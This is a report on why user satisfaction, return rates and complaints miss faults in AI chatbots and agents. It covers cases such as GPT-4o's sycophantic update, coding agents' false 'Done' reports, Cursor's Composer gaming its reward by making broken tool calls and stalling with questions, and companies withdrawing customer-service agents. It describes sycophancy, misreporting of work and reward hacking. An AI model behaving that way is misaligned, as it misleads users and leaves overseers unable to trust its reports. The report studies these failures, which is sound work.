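Churn can only reveal faults that drive people away. People may keep using an AI system and rate it highly even when its behaviour is harmful. They may not notice the harm, as when a coding agent wrongly reports that a fix works and nobody checks. They may like the behaviour, as when a chatbot praises a poor business plan. Or the harm may fall on someone else, as when an airline's AI agent grants a refund that the airline's policy forbids.

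Harm that users enjoy can even raise retention. The best-documented example comes from a chatbot, ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic, tending to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

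The problem began in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's rewards include whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's Model Spec. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users may give a flawed answer a thumbs-up because they sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

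The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI ran evaluations of maths, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. Those who had the new version seemed to like it. The only bad sign was that some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off.

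OpenAI released the update because of the positive response in the A/B test. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. It has since described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good.

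### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says that its A/B tests track usage patterns, but it doesn't say that the update raised the return rate.

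The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific concern, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague one.

Users began complaining as soon as the update was released. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Within days OpenAI restored its late-March version, called GG. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the more extreme version, but GG still had a milder form of the same fault.

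Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Press reports also can't establish how far the chatbot caused each crisis.

An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. A search for complaints would have missed these messages, and so would a search for worsening mood like the one in OpenAI's later sentiment study.

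### Why the test scores and the complaints disagreed

The A/B results and the complaints could both have been accurate, because an average can rise while some users become much less happy. Suppose users have a 50% chance of returning the next day, and an update raises it to 52% for 95% of them but lowers it to 30% for the other 5%. The overall return rate rises to 50.9%, so the update passes the test, even though 5% of users now have a strong reason to complain.

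Ratings and return rates also don't show users' reasons. A rise in thumbs-up ratings could mean that answers had become more accurate or more flattering, whereas the text of the cereal café exchange left little doubt that the answer was flattery. That user was joking and already knew the idea was bad. Someone who sincerely hoped to open the café would have had less reason to object to the answer and could have lost more by believing it.

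Users can also defend a harmful trait in written complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used that model every day. A company that only counted complaints might have concluded that the safer model was the faulty one. Someone has to read the complaints and compare what users are asking for with a standard set beforehand, such as the Model Spec.

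### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider range of harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

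- **Reality distortion:** Claude might lead the user into false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having Claude script each message to a partner.

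A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because two people choosing among the four levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

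The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The last two columns show whether the share of thumbs-up ratings was above or below the sample average.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential (% of conversations) | Signs that it occurred (% of conversations) | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs that it occurred |
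|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076 | 0.048 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | 0.01 to 0.1 | None detected | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.018 | Above average | Below average |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day. They also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

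The higher approval doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who asked for a verdict on their partner may just have liked getting a direct reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so topic alone doesn't explain the result.

The lower approval among people who had acted on Claude's advice is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", which made low ratings likely. The results for reality distortion are more troubling. Some people adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and users who still believe something false can't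 report it as an error.

### False reports and unnoticed costs in agents

Coding agents work mostly in the technical areas where Sharma and colleagues found the least disempowerment, but their users can miss other problems. Many developers read only the agent's report of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports with records of the work and found that 162 (37%) made at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. The sample comes from developers who had published their logs, and the researchers don't present 37% as the rate for all coding agents.

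In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. The tests and the upload were real, which made the report convincing. The user discovered the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts.

Users don't like false reports once they discover them. Yang and colleagues also studied cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work. Even so, users seem to be satisfied with a false report only until somebody checks it, whereas users who enjoy flattery may go on enjoying it.

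Complaints do catch some cases in which an agent misreports its own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 episodes in 20,574 coding sessions in which developers visibly objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became rarer overall, but a growing share concerned inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more reliably than honest reporting. Because the study counts only what developers noticed, the growing share may also reflect developers getting better at spotting false reports.

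Customer-service agents can leave a good impression without doing the job. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers and rated how satisfying they were. Of the conversations rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A satisfied rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 for failure and was almost useless as evidence of success. Ratings of whether the customer would return were no better. Among the deliberately weakened agents, one that stopped halfway through its task received the highest rating.

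An AI judge did better when it could read the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all those it assessed. The human raters only read the conversations and had no refund at stake. A real customer would presumably be less satisfied when the money didn't arrive, but Zhou and colleagues found similar results among people who had talked to the agent themselves.

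In contrast, *TOM-SWE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.74 between satisfaction with a coding agent and whether it completed the task. The paper examined 44 cases in which satisfaction was high despite a failure, and concluded that users were giving credit for careful work and had not been misled. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, simulated users often mistook failed tasks for finished ones and were sometimes dissatisfied with completed tasks. Satisfaction may be more informative when the user can easily see the result, though these studies don't isolate that factor.

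An agent's work can also harm someone who never rates it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service. Anthropic had secretly given some participants a stronger model, and they got better outcomes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that there were 69 participants and that those with weaker agents did not realise they were at a disadvantage. Nothing here suggests that the stronger agents cheated. But if an agent did win a higher price by deceiving the buyer, the seller would be pleased and the buyer might never know. A developer who inherits a project along with a false report could be misled in the same way.

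The warning from the chatbot cases therefore applies to agents, but mostly because users don't see the harm. Such harm is easier to detect by other means, because an agent's work leaves records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with those records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. There are no comparable records for checking whether a chatbot's praise was deserved. Agents that handle personal matters could combine both problems, because an agent that sends a message itself takes away the chance to reconsider that a chatbot's user would have had.

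### Measuring satisfaction over a longer period

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help when users change their minds. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to a message Claude wrote, send it, regret it the next day, and rate it much lower in a survey a week later.

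But dependence also brings people back. If the employees' account of the A/B test is right, daily return rates would have favoured HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Even so, a company can't assume its most loyal users are the ones it helps most.

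Asking about satisfaction is better than counting visits, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost every action and dismissed friends, family or therapy as inadequate. Such a person might sincerely report high satisfaction for years. A more useful survey would ask about a particular decision, such as whether the user sent a message and would send it again. Even that survey wouldn't detect false beliefs, so someone other than the user would have to check the facts.

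Companies also have commercial reasons to keep watching return rates. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that people returning to ChatGPT shows that it is useful, which is often true. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

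### Training a model on its users' reactions

User reactions become less useful for finding faults once a company trains a model to improve them. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 sessions contain a fault, and that users complain in 40% of faulty sessions and 5% of sound ones. The company receives 400 + 450 = 850 complaints. Training could reduce that number in two ways:

| | Faulty sessions | Complaints in faulty sessions | Total complaints | Likelihood ratio of a complaint |
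|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 40% | 850 | 8 |
| Model makes half as many faults | 500 | 40% | 675 | 8 |
| Model makes faults half as noticeable | 1,000 | 20% | 650 | 4 |

The model that hides its faults gets slightly fewer complaints than the model that halves its faults, so a company that looked only at complaints would prefer the one that hides them. Each remaining complaint is also weaker evidence of a fault than before.

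Cursor's coding model, Composer, has found ways around this kind of training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In an A/B test, this reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. But Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Users have little reason to complain about a question that looks reasonable. Cursor noticed this second problem through monitoring and corrected the rewards for both.

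Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each of a model's attempts to cheat becomes a bug report. This is a good argument for faults that users notice, but they add that the reward must truly capture what users want. The thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o may have captured what many users wanted at the time, but it still helped produce a model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

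Choosing versions by their A/B test results has a similar but weaker effect, even without training on user reactions. A company that releases the version with the highest return rate favours whatever raised that rate, whether it was accuracy or flattery.

Combining user approval with other goals can limit the damage. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't discourage the behaviour, though raw thumbs-up ratings might have encouraged it more.

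Replacing users with an automatic detector doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against their detector could teach the agents to evade it. They cite a model that simulated the results of an agent's tool calls. It learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from AI judges without making the simulation more accurate.

A company that trains on user reactions therefore needs evidence that it doesn't use for training or for choosing versions, such as regular checks of randomly selected sessions against the agent's records. In the example above, complaints fell by about the same amount whether the model had improved or had only learned to hide its faults. A thorough check of 500 random sessions would find about 25 faulty ones in the first case and about 50 in the second.

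## Reading reports that companies have withdrawn their agents

Most companies keep their session logs and churn figures private. Outsiders usually learn that an agent has run into trouble from news that a customer organisation has withdrawn it. Giving up an agent that works would be expensive, so a withdrawal looks like strong evidence of a fault. But journalists write about "scrapped" and "rolled back" agents when quite different things have happened. Five questions help to tell them apart:

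1. Who withdrew what? The company may have switched the agent off, gone back to last week's version, or kept the agent and hired more people to work beside it.
2. Which users lost it? An agent can vanish from a trial in a hundred restaurants, or from the phone line but not the website.
3. What evidence did the company have? It may have acted on error rates, complaints or repeat contacts, but also on running costs, which reveal little about reliability.
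4. Did the company repair the agent, replace it or give the work back to people? A company that buys a rival's agent for the same job still believes an agent can do it.
5. Who gains from the story? A supplier may have a remedy to sell, a union may be fighting job cuts, and a chief executive may be courting investors.

### What Sinch asked

Sinch (2026), which sells communications infrastructure, announced in May 2026 that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicates with customers. The figure was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails (the controls on what an agent may do) as fully mature.

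The survey covered 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel company recruited them. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the sample excluded organisations that were neither using such agents nor planning to. The 74% applies only to organisations that had put an agent into use. If those organisations are the 62% of the sample with a live agent, about 1,160 respondents reported a withdrawal, or 46% of everyone surveyed.

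Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) shows that the question was whether the organisation had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure". Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) gives the global answers. The last column shows them recalculated as shares of the withdrawals.

| Answer | Organisations with a deployed agent | Organisations reporting a withdrawal |
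|---|---|---|
| Yes, exposure of personal data | 31% | 42% |
| Yes, hallucination or risk to the brand | 22% | 30% |
| Yes, lack of auditability | 16% | 22% |
| Yes, another governance reason | 4% | 5% |
| No | 24% | – |
| Don't know | 2% | – |

More than a fifth of the organisations that withdrew an agent cited "lack of auditability", which Sinch interprets as being unable to diagnose what went wrong. If that is right, these organisations never found the fault and would have struggled to connect any complaint to a cause. But a company could also give this answer if it knew of no mistakes by its agent and its auditors objected that nobody could check for them.

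None of the answers mentions cost, or customers leaving, complaining or asking for a human. A company that dropped its agent because customers avoided it would have had to choose "no" or a reason that didn't fit. The survey comes closest to customers' behaviour in a question where managers estimated the main effect of an agent's failure. In their answers, 35% of organisations chose extra work for human staff and 34% chose damage to reputation and trust.

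### "At least one rollback" is not a failure rate

ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes the 74% as a "high rate of failure". But an organisation with twenty agents counts as a "yes" if it has withdrawn one of them once. Suppose an organisation has *n* agents, and each has the same independent chance *p* of a withdrawal at some point. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a figure of 74% implies

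$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.74)^{1/n}$$

With one agent per organisation, *p* is 74%; with three it is 36%, and with ten it is 13%. Sinch reports that the average deployment covers 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and phone, but does not say how many separate agents that involves.

"Rolled back" can also mean restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025 while ChatGPT stayed available. If a company updates its agent 50 times and has a 2.7% chance of reversing each update, it has a 74% chance of reversing at least one.

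The survey probably also misses some of the worst failures. A company that shut down its only agent and gave up on the idea would not have qualified to take part. Most of the withdrawals Sinch counted were therefore probably temporary or partial.

### Does better monitoring explain the 81%?

Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, says that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, since a company that checks its agent's conversations will find leaks that another company misses. But at least three other things could explain the seven-point gap.

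Organisations with mature guardrails may have more agents. If each agent has a 13% chance of being withdrawn, going from ten agents to twelve raises the chance of at least one withdrawal from about 74% to about 80%. Withdrawals may also lead to better guardrails. A company that withdrew an agent in 2024 because it leaked customer data might have strengthened its controls in 2025, and would then have appeared in the 2026 survey as a mature organisation that had withdrawn an agent. Strict companies may also switch agents off over problems that others tolerate.

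The reported rate of withdrawals may also depend on who answered. Among technical leaders, 77% reported withdrawals, compared with 69% of business leaders, a bigger gap than the one Morris is explaining. To test the monitoring explanation, researchers would have to compare organisations with similar numbers of agents and find out when each withdrawal happened and whether staff or customers noticed the fault first.

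Sinch applies its explanation inconsistently. It warns that organisations with no withdrawals may just have poor visibility, yet its North American brochure, *The AI Production Paradox*, treats that region's low withdrawal rate of 63% as a sign of success. Morris also argues that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would have fewer rollbacks. But if those teams have more rollbacks because they detect more faults, the higher rate doesn't show that governance fails to prevent faults.

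In the brochure, Sinch tells readers that the problem is their "comms infrastructure", which Sinch sells, rather than their AI. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying agents. But by Sinch's own figures, confident organisations were about as likely to have withdrawn an agent as organisations overall (75% compared with 74%). Sinch also points out that 91% of organisations that had withdrawn an agent had evaluated or were evaluating a new communications provider, but 86% of all organisations had at least held exploratory talks with one.

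Although the survey's sponsor has an interest in the results, the survey is reasonable evidence that large companies often have to reverse something after release. It is poor evidence of how often agents fail or what would prevent those failures.

### Klarna kept its agent

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched a customer-service assistant in early 2024 that could handle refunds and returns. *Klarna*, published by OpenAI, whose models the assistant uses, gives results from the first month. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

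In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna would now make sure that customers could always reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme then had two freelance workers, and that Klarna still called itself "very much" AI-first. A spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that the AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (GPA, 2025) reports that by November Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year.

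So Klarna changed its hiring policy but kept the agent. It is less clear what its customers did. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that they had increasingly voiced frustration over impersonal service and limited access to people, but she gave no figures. Later that month, CX Dive (2025) covered Klarna's results for the first quarter of 2025, in which the company reported steady satisfaction and a customer service cost of $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier.

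Average satisfaction can hold steady while quality falls if the assistant takes the easy questions and customers with difficult problems struggle to reach anyone who can help. Some customers may also have preferred people even though the assistant worked well for them. Siemiatkowski also had commercial reasons for the change, since he hoped to replace thousands of outsourced workers and was preparing to list the company on the stock market. In September, on the day Klarna raised $1.37 billion, he told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs, and that investors would look for growth and at what it offered its customers (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

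### Commonwealth Bank reversed job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but it reversed the decision in August. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bank "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and reports the spokesperson's statement that the roles were not redundant. The bank admitted a mistake about staffing, but it didn't say that the bot had failed or that it was switching the bot off.

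The evidence about customers comes from two sides of a dispute. The bank had claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union was challenging the bank before Australia's workplace tribunal, and its article ends by inviting readers to become members.

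Both could be right. If demand rose from 50,000 calls a week to 55,000 (invented totals) and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would have received 53,000 calls, more than before, even though the bot was doing what the bank claimed. Alternatively, the bot may have failed many callers, who rang again and added to the total. The bank could distinguish these explanations by counting repeat calls from people who had just used the bot. The bank may also have overestimated how many jobs the bot could replace, since 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 people is about nine each per working day, which sounds light for a call centre.

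The case shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not how reliable the bot was, because no test results for the bot are public.

### McDonald's replaced its order taker

McDonald's did switch its agent off. In June 2024 it announced the end of a trial with IBM in which software took spoken orders at more than 100 drive-throughs. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes scores of complaints, many on social media. In one video, customers laugh and ask the software to stop as it keeps adding orders of chicken nuggets.

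Viral videos are a poor guide to how often errors happen, because people rarely film correct orders. *McDonald's to end AI drive-through test with IBM*, a CNBC report, has better evidence. It quotes a note written that spring by Peter Saleh, a restaurant analyst at the investment bank BTIG. According to the note, franchisees, who run most of the restaurants, put accuracy in the low-to-mid 80% range, so roughly one order in six was wrong. They also complained of high running costs. Saleh thought the software needed to be at least 95% accurate and cheaper than a person. McDonald's declined to comment on its accuracy, and IBM called the technology "fast and accurate".

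Meimandi and colleagues use McDonald's as an example of agents that score well in tests and then fail in use, but they give no test score for the McDonald's agent. If Saleh's figure is right, the people running the trial could see the problem without waiting for customers to leave. Poor accuracy is the most likely reason for the withdrawal, although cost alone may have been enough. McDonald's had also begun a wider partnership with Google Cloud six months earlier, which gave it a reason to change supplier.

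The company then tried again with Google's technology. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026) reports tests at five restaurants and cites a franchisee's claim on X that the new system had taken more than a million orders, about 90% of them without help from staff. McDonald's plans to start a US rollout in 2027 and puts the new agent's accuracy above 90%, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). This self-reported accuracy could still be below Saleh's 95%. McDonald's rejected one product in 2024 but did not give up on agents that take orders.

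### Salesforce cut the number of its agents

A more recent case involves employees instead of customers. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) quotes Andy White, who oversees this work, as saying, "We chased too much all at once and didn't have enough focus."

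White doesn't describe how employees reacted or how the discarded agents had performed in tests. Some may have been unreliable, and others may have worked perfectly on unimportant tasks. Salesforce sells the same technology to customers, so it also has an interest in presenting the reduction as a lesson in focus. In Sinch's terms, a company that retired hundreds of agents for lack of focus would have had no governance failure to report.

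### Cancelled pilots and abandoned projects

A company can end a pilot because its testing found a fault. Cando Rail and Terminals, a North American railway company, tested a chatbot to help employees study safety material. LexisNexis' *Business leaders agree AI is the future* reports that the models misread, forgot or invented parts of the Canadian Rail Operating Rules, a document of about 100 pages. Cando dropped the project for the time being. It found the fault before it depended on the chatbot, so this case is almost the opposite of a failure that tests missed and users revealed.

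Surveys and forecasts of abandoned projects mix such cases with projects that ran out of money or had no buyer, and they differ in what they count.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't a rate of agent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sinch: 74% | Organisations that had ever withdrawn a deployed agent over governance | One withdrawal among many agents is enough |
| Gartner: half | Generative AI projects forecast to end after a proof of concept | A prediction about projects that mostly never reached users |
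| IBM: one in four | AI projects that delivered the promised return, in a survey of 2,000 chief executives | A reliable agent can still lose money |
| BCG: 5% | Executives who saw widespread value from AI, out of 1,250 | Covers all uses of AI across a company |

Sinch quotes the forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. A proof of concept is a small trial of whether an idea can work. Gartner's figure is a share of projects, while Sinch's is a share of organisations, most of which probably still had an agent running. The first two rows therefore can't be combined to conclude that half of all projects end early, 74% of the rest fail later, and only 13% survive.

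In a smaller survey in March 2025, the research firm CB Insights asked more than 40 customers of AI agents about their difficulties. Nearly half mentioned reliability, more than any other concern. One of them had received partly processed information and hallucinations, according to *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025). The problems these customers described were not necessarily reasons for giving up their agents.

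### Agents that companies kept or expanded

Many companies keep their agents, but these cases make fewer headlines. In Sinch's survey, 98% of organisations were increasing their investment in AI communications, though some of that money will go toward repairs. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan used agents for six months to process about $500 million of invoices for one product line. Its chief information officer told Lazzaro that the savings were significant and that the company planned to extend the system to other products.

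In contrast to the McDonald's trial, the voice agent at the burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the share of orders that need help from staff has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The chain plans to use the agent at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

Reports of success need the same five questions. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent has improved, or that busy staff have stopped correcting it. Outside observers can help, as when the trade magazine *QSR* sent mystery shoppers to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Without help from an employee, AI completed 40% of the orders it took, double the share of the year before. That is progress, but it is well below the 90% that the franchisee reported for McDonald's, though the two figures aren't directly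 comparable because the chains and methods differ. Neither figure measures whether customers got the right food. A chain could check this by comparing the rates of refunds and remade meals for orders taken by AI and by staff.

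## Using complaints and incident databases

When a company withdraws an agent, it makes the news because the whole company has changed its plans. When an agent fails one customer, outsiders hear about it only if the customer complains and somebody publishes the complaint. Several organisations collect published complaints in searchable databases, but cases and details are lost at every step between the failure and the database entry.

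### How a refund dispute became public

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the steps unusually clearly. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel.

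Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until 5 February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. In February 2024, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

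The ruling came 15 months after the conversation and a year after the airline had acknowledged the fault. If Moffatt had taken the coupon, there would have been no ruling. Nobody outside Air Canada knows how many other travellers got the same answer. Some may have paid the full fare and given up when an employee told them the rule.

A tester could have caught this with an ordinary test, by asking the chatbot whether a traveller could apply after the flight and comparing the answer with the page it linked to. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have used scripted answers instead of a language model. It also only gave information, so the case is indirect evidence about agents that carry out tasks.

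Few people pursue a complaint as far as Moffatt did. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. Fraud victims have a clearer grievance than someone confused by a chatbot, though embarrassment may stop some of them from complaining.

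As a rough estimate, one agent failure in a hundred leads to a complaint to an outside body. This assumes that users react visibly to 21% of failures, as in the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, and that 4.8% of those users complain. The two percentages come from very different settings, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The complaints also wouldn't be a random sample of failures, because people are more likely to persist if they lost money, kept a screenshot and have time to argue.

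### What the databases record

Anyone can submit published sources to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which describe a qualifying event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to select events for its own database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out the events in which AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD's database.

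The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator, publishes records of complaints it receives directly from customers of banks, lenders and other financial companies. It passes each complaint to the company for a response.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies cases | Anyone with a published source | Software that reads the news | Customers |
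| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual harm (an incident) or potential harm (a hazard) | A complaint about a financial product or service |
| Main fields | Event, date, developer, deployer, system, harmed party | Summary, country, industry, type and severity of harm | Date, product, issue, company, company's response, and the customer's account if they agree |
| Departures | No field | No field | Only disputes about closing an account |
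| Amount of use | No field | No field | No field |

The regulator's data are closest to customers' own words but have no field for whether AI was involved. A researcher would have to search the written complaints for words such as "chatbot" and would miss complaints from customers who thought they were dealing with a person.

The two AI databases also define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that such definitions affect what people report and investigate. If an agent prepares a payment to a fraudster and a bank employee stops it, the AI Incident Database can record the event as a near-harm incident, while the OECD's definitions classify it as a hazard. A count of incidents would therefore include the event only in the AI Incident Database.

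Both leave out most of the everyday failures that could make people give up on an agent. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to exclude degraded performance and ordinary customer inconvenience unless there is evidence of meaningful further effects, and usually to exclude a wrong answer that nobody relied on. Under these rules, the weeks of forgetful and repetitive work that Claude Code's users complained about in 2026 would probably not qualify unless somebody had documented a serious loss. These rules are sensible for a database of harms, which would otherwise fill up with software bugs.

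### Cursor's invented login policy

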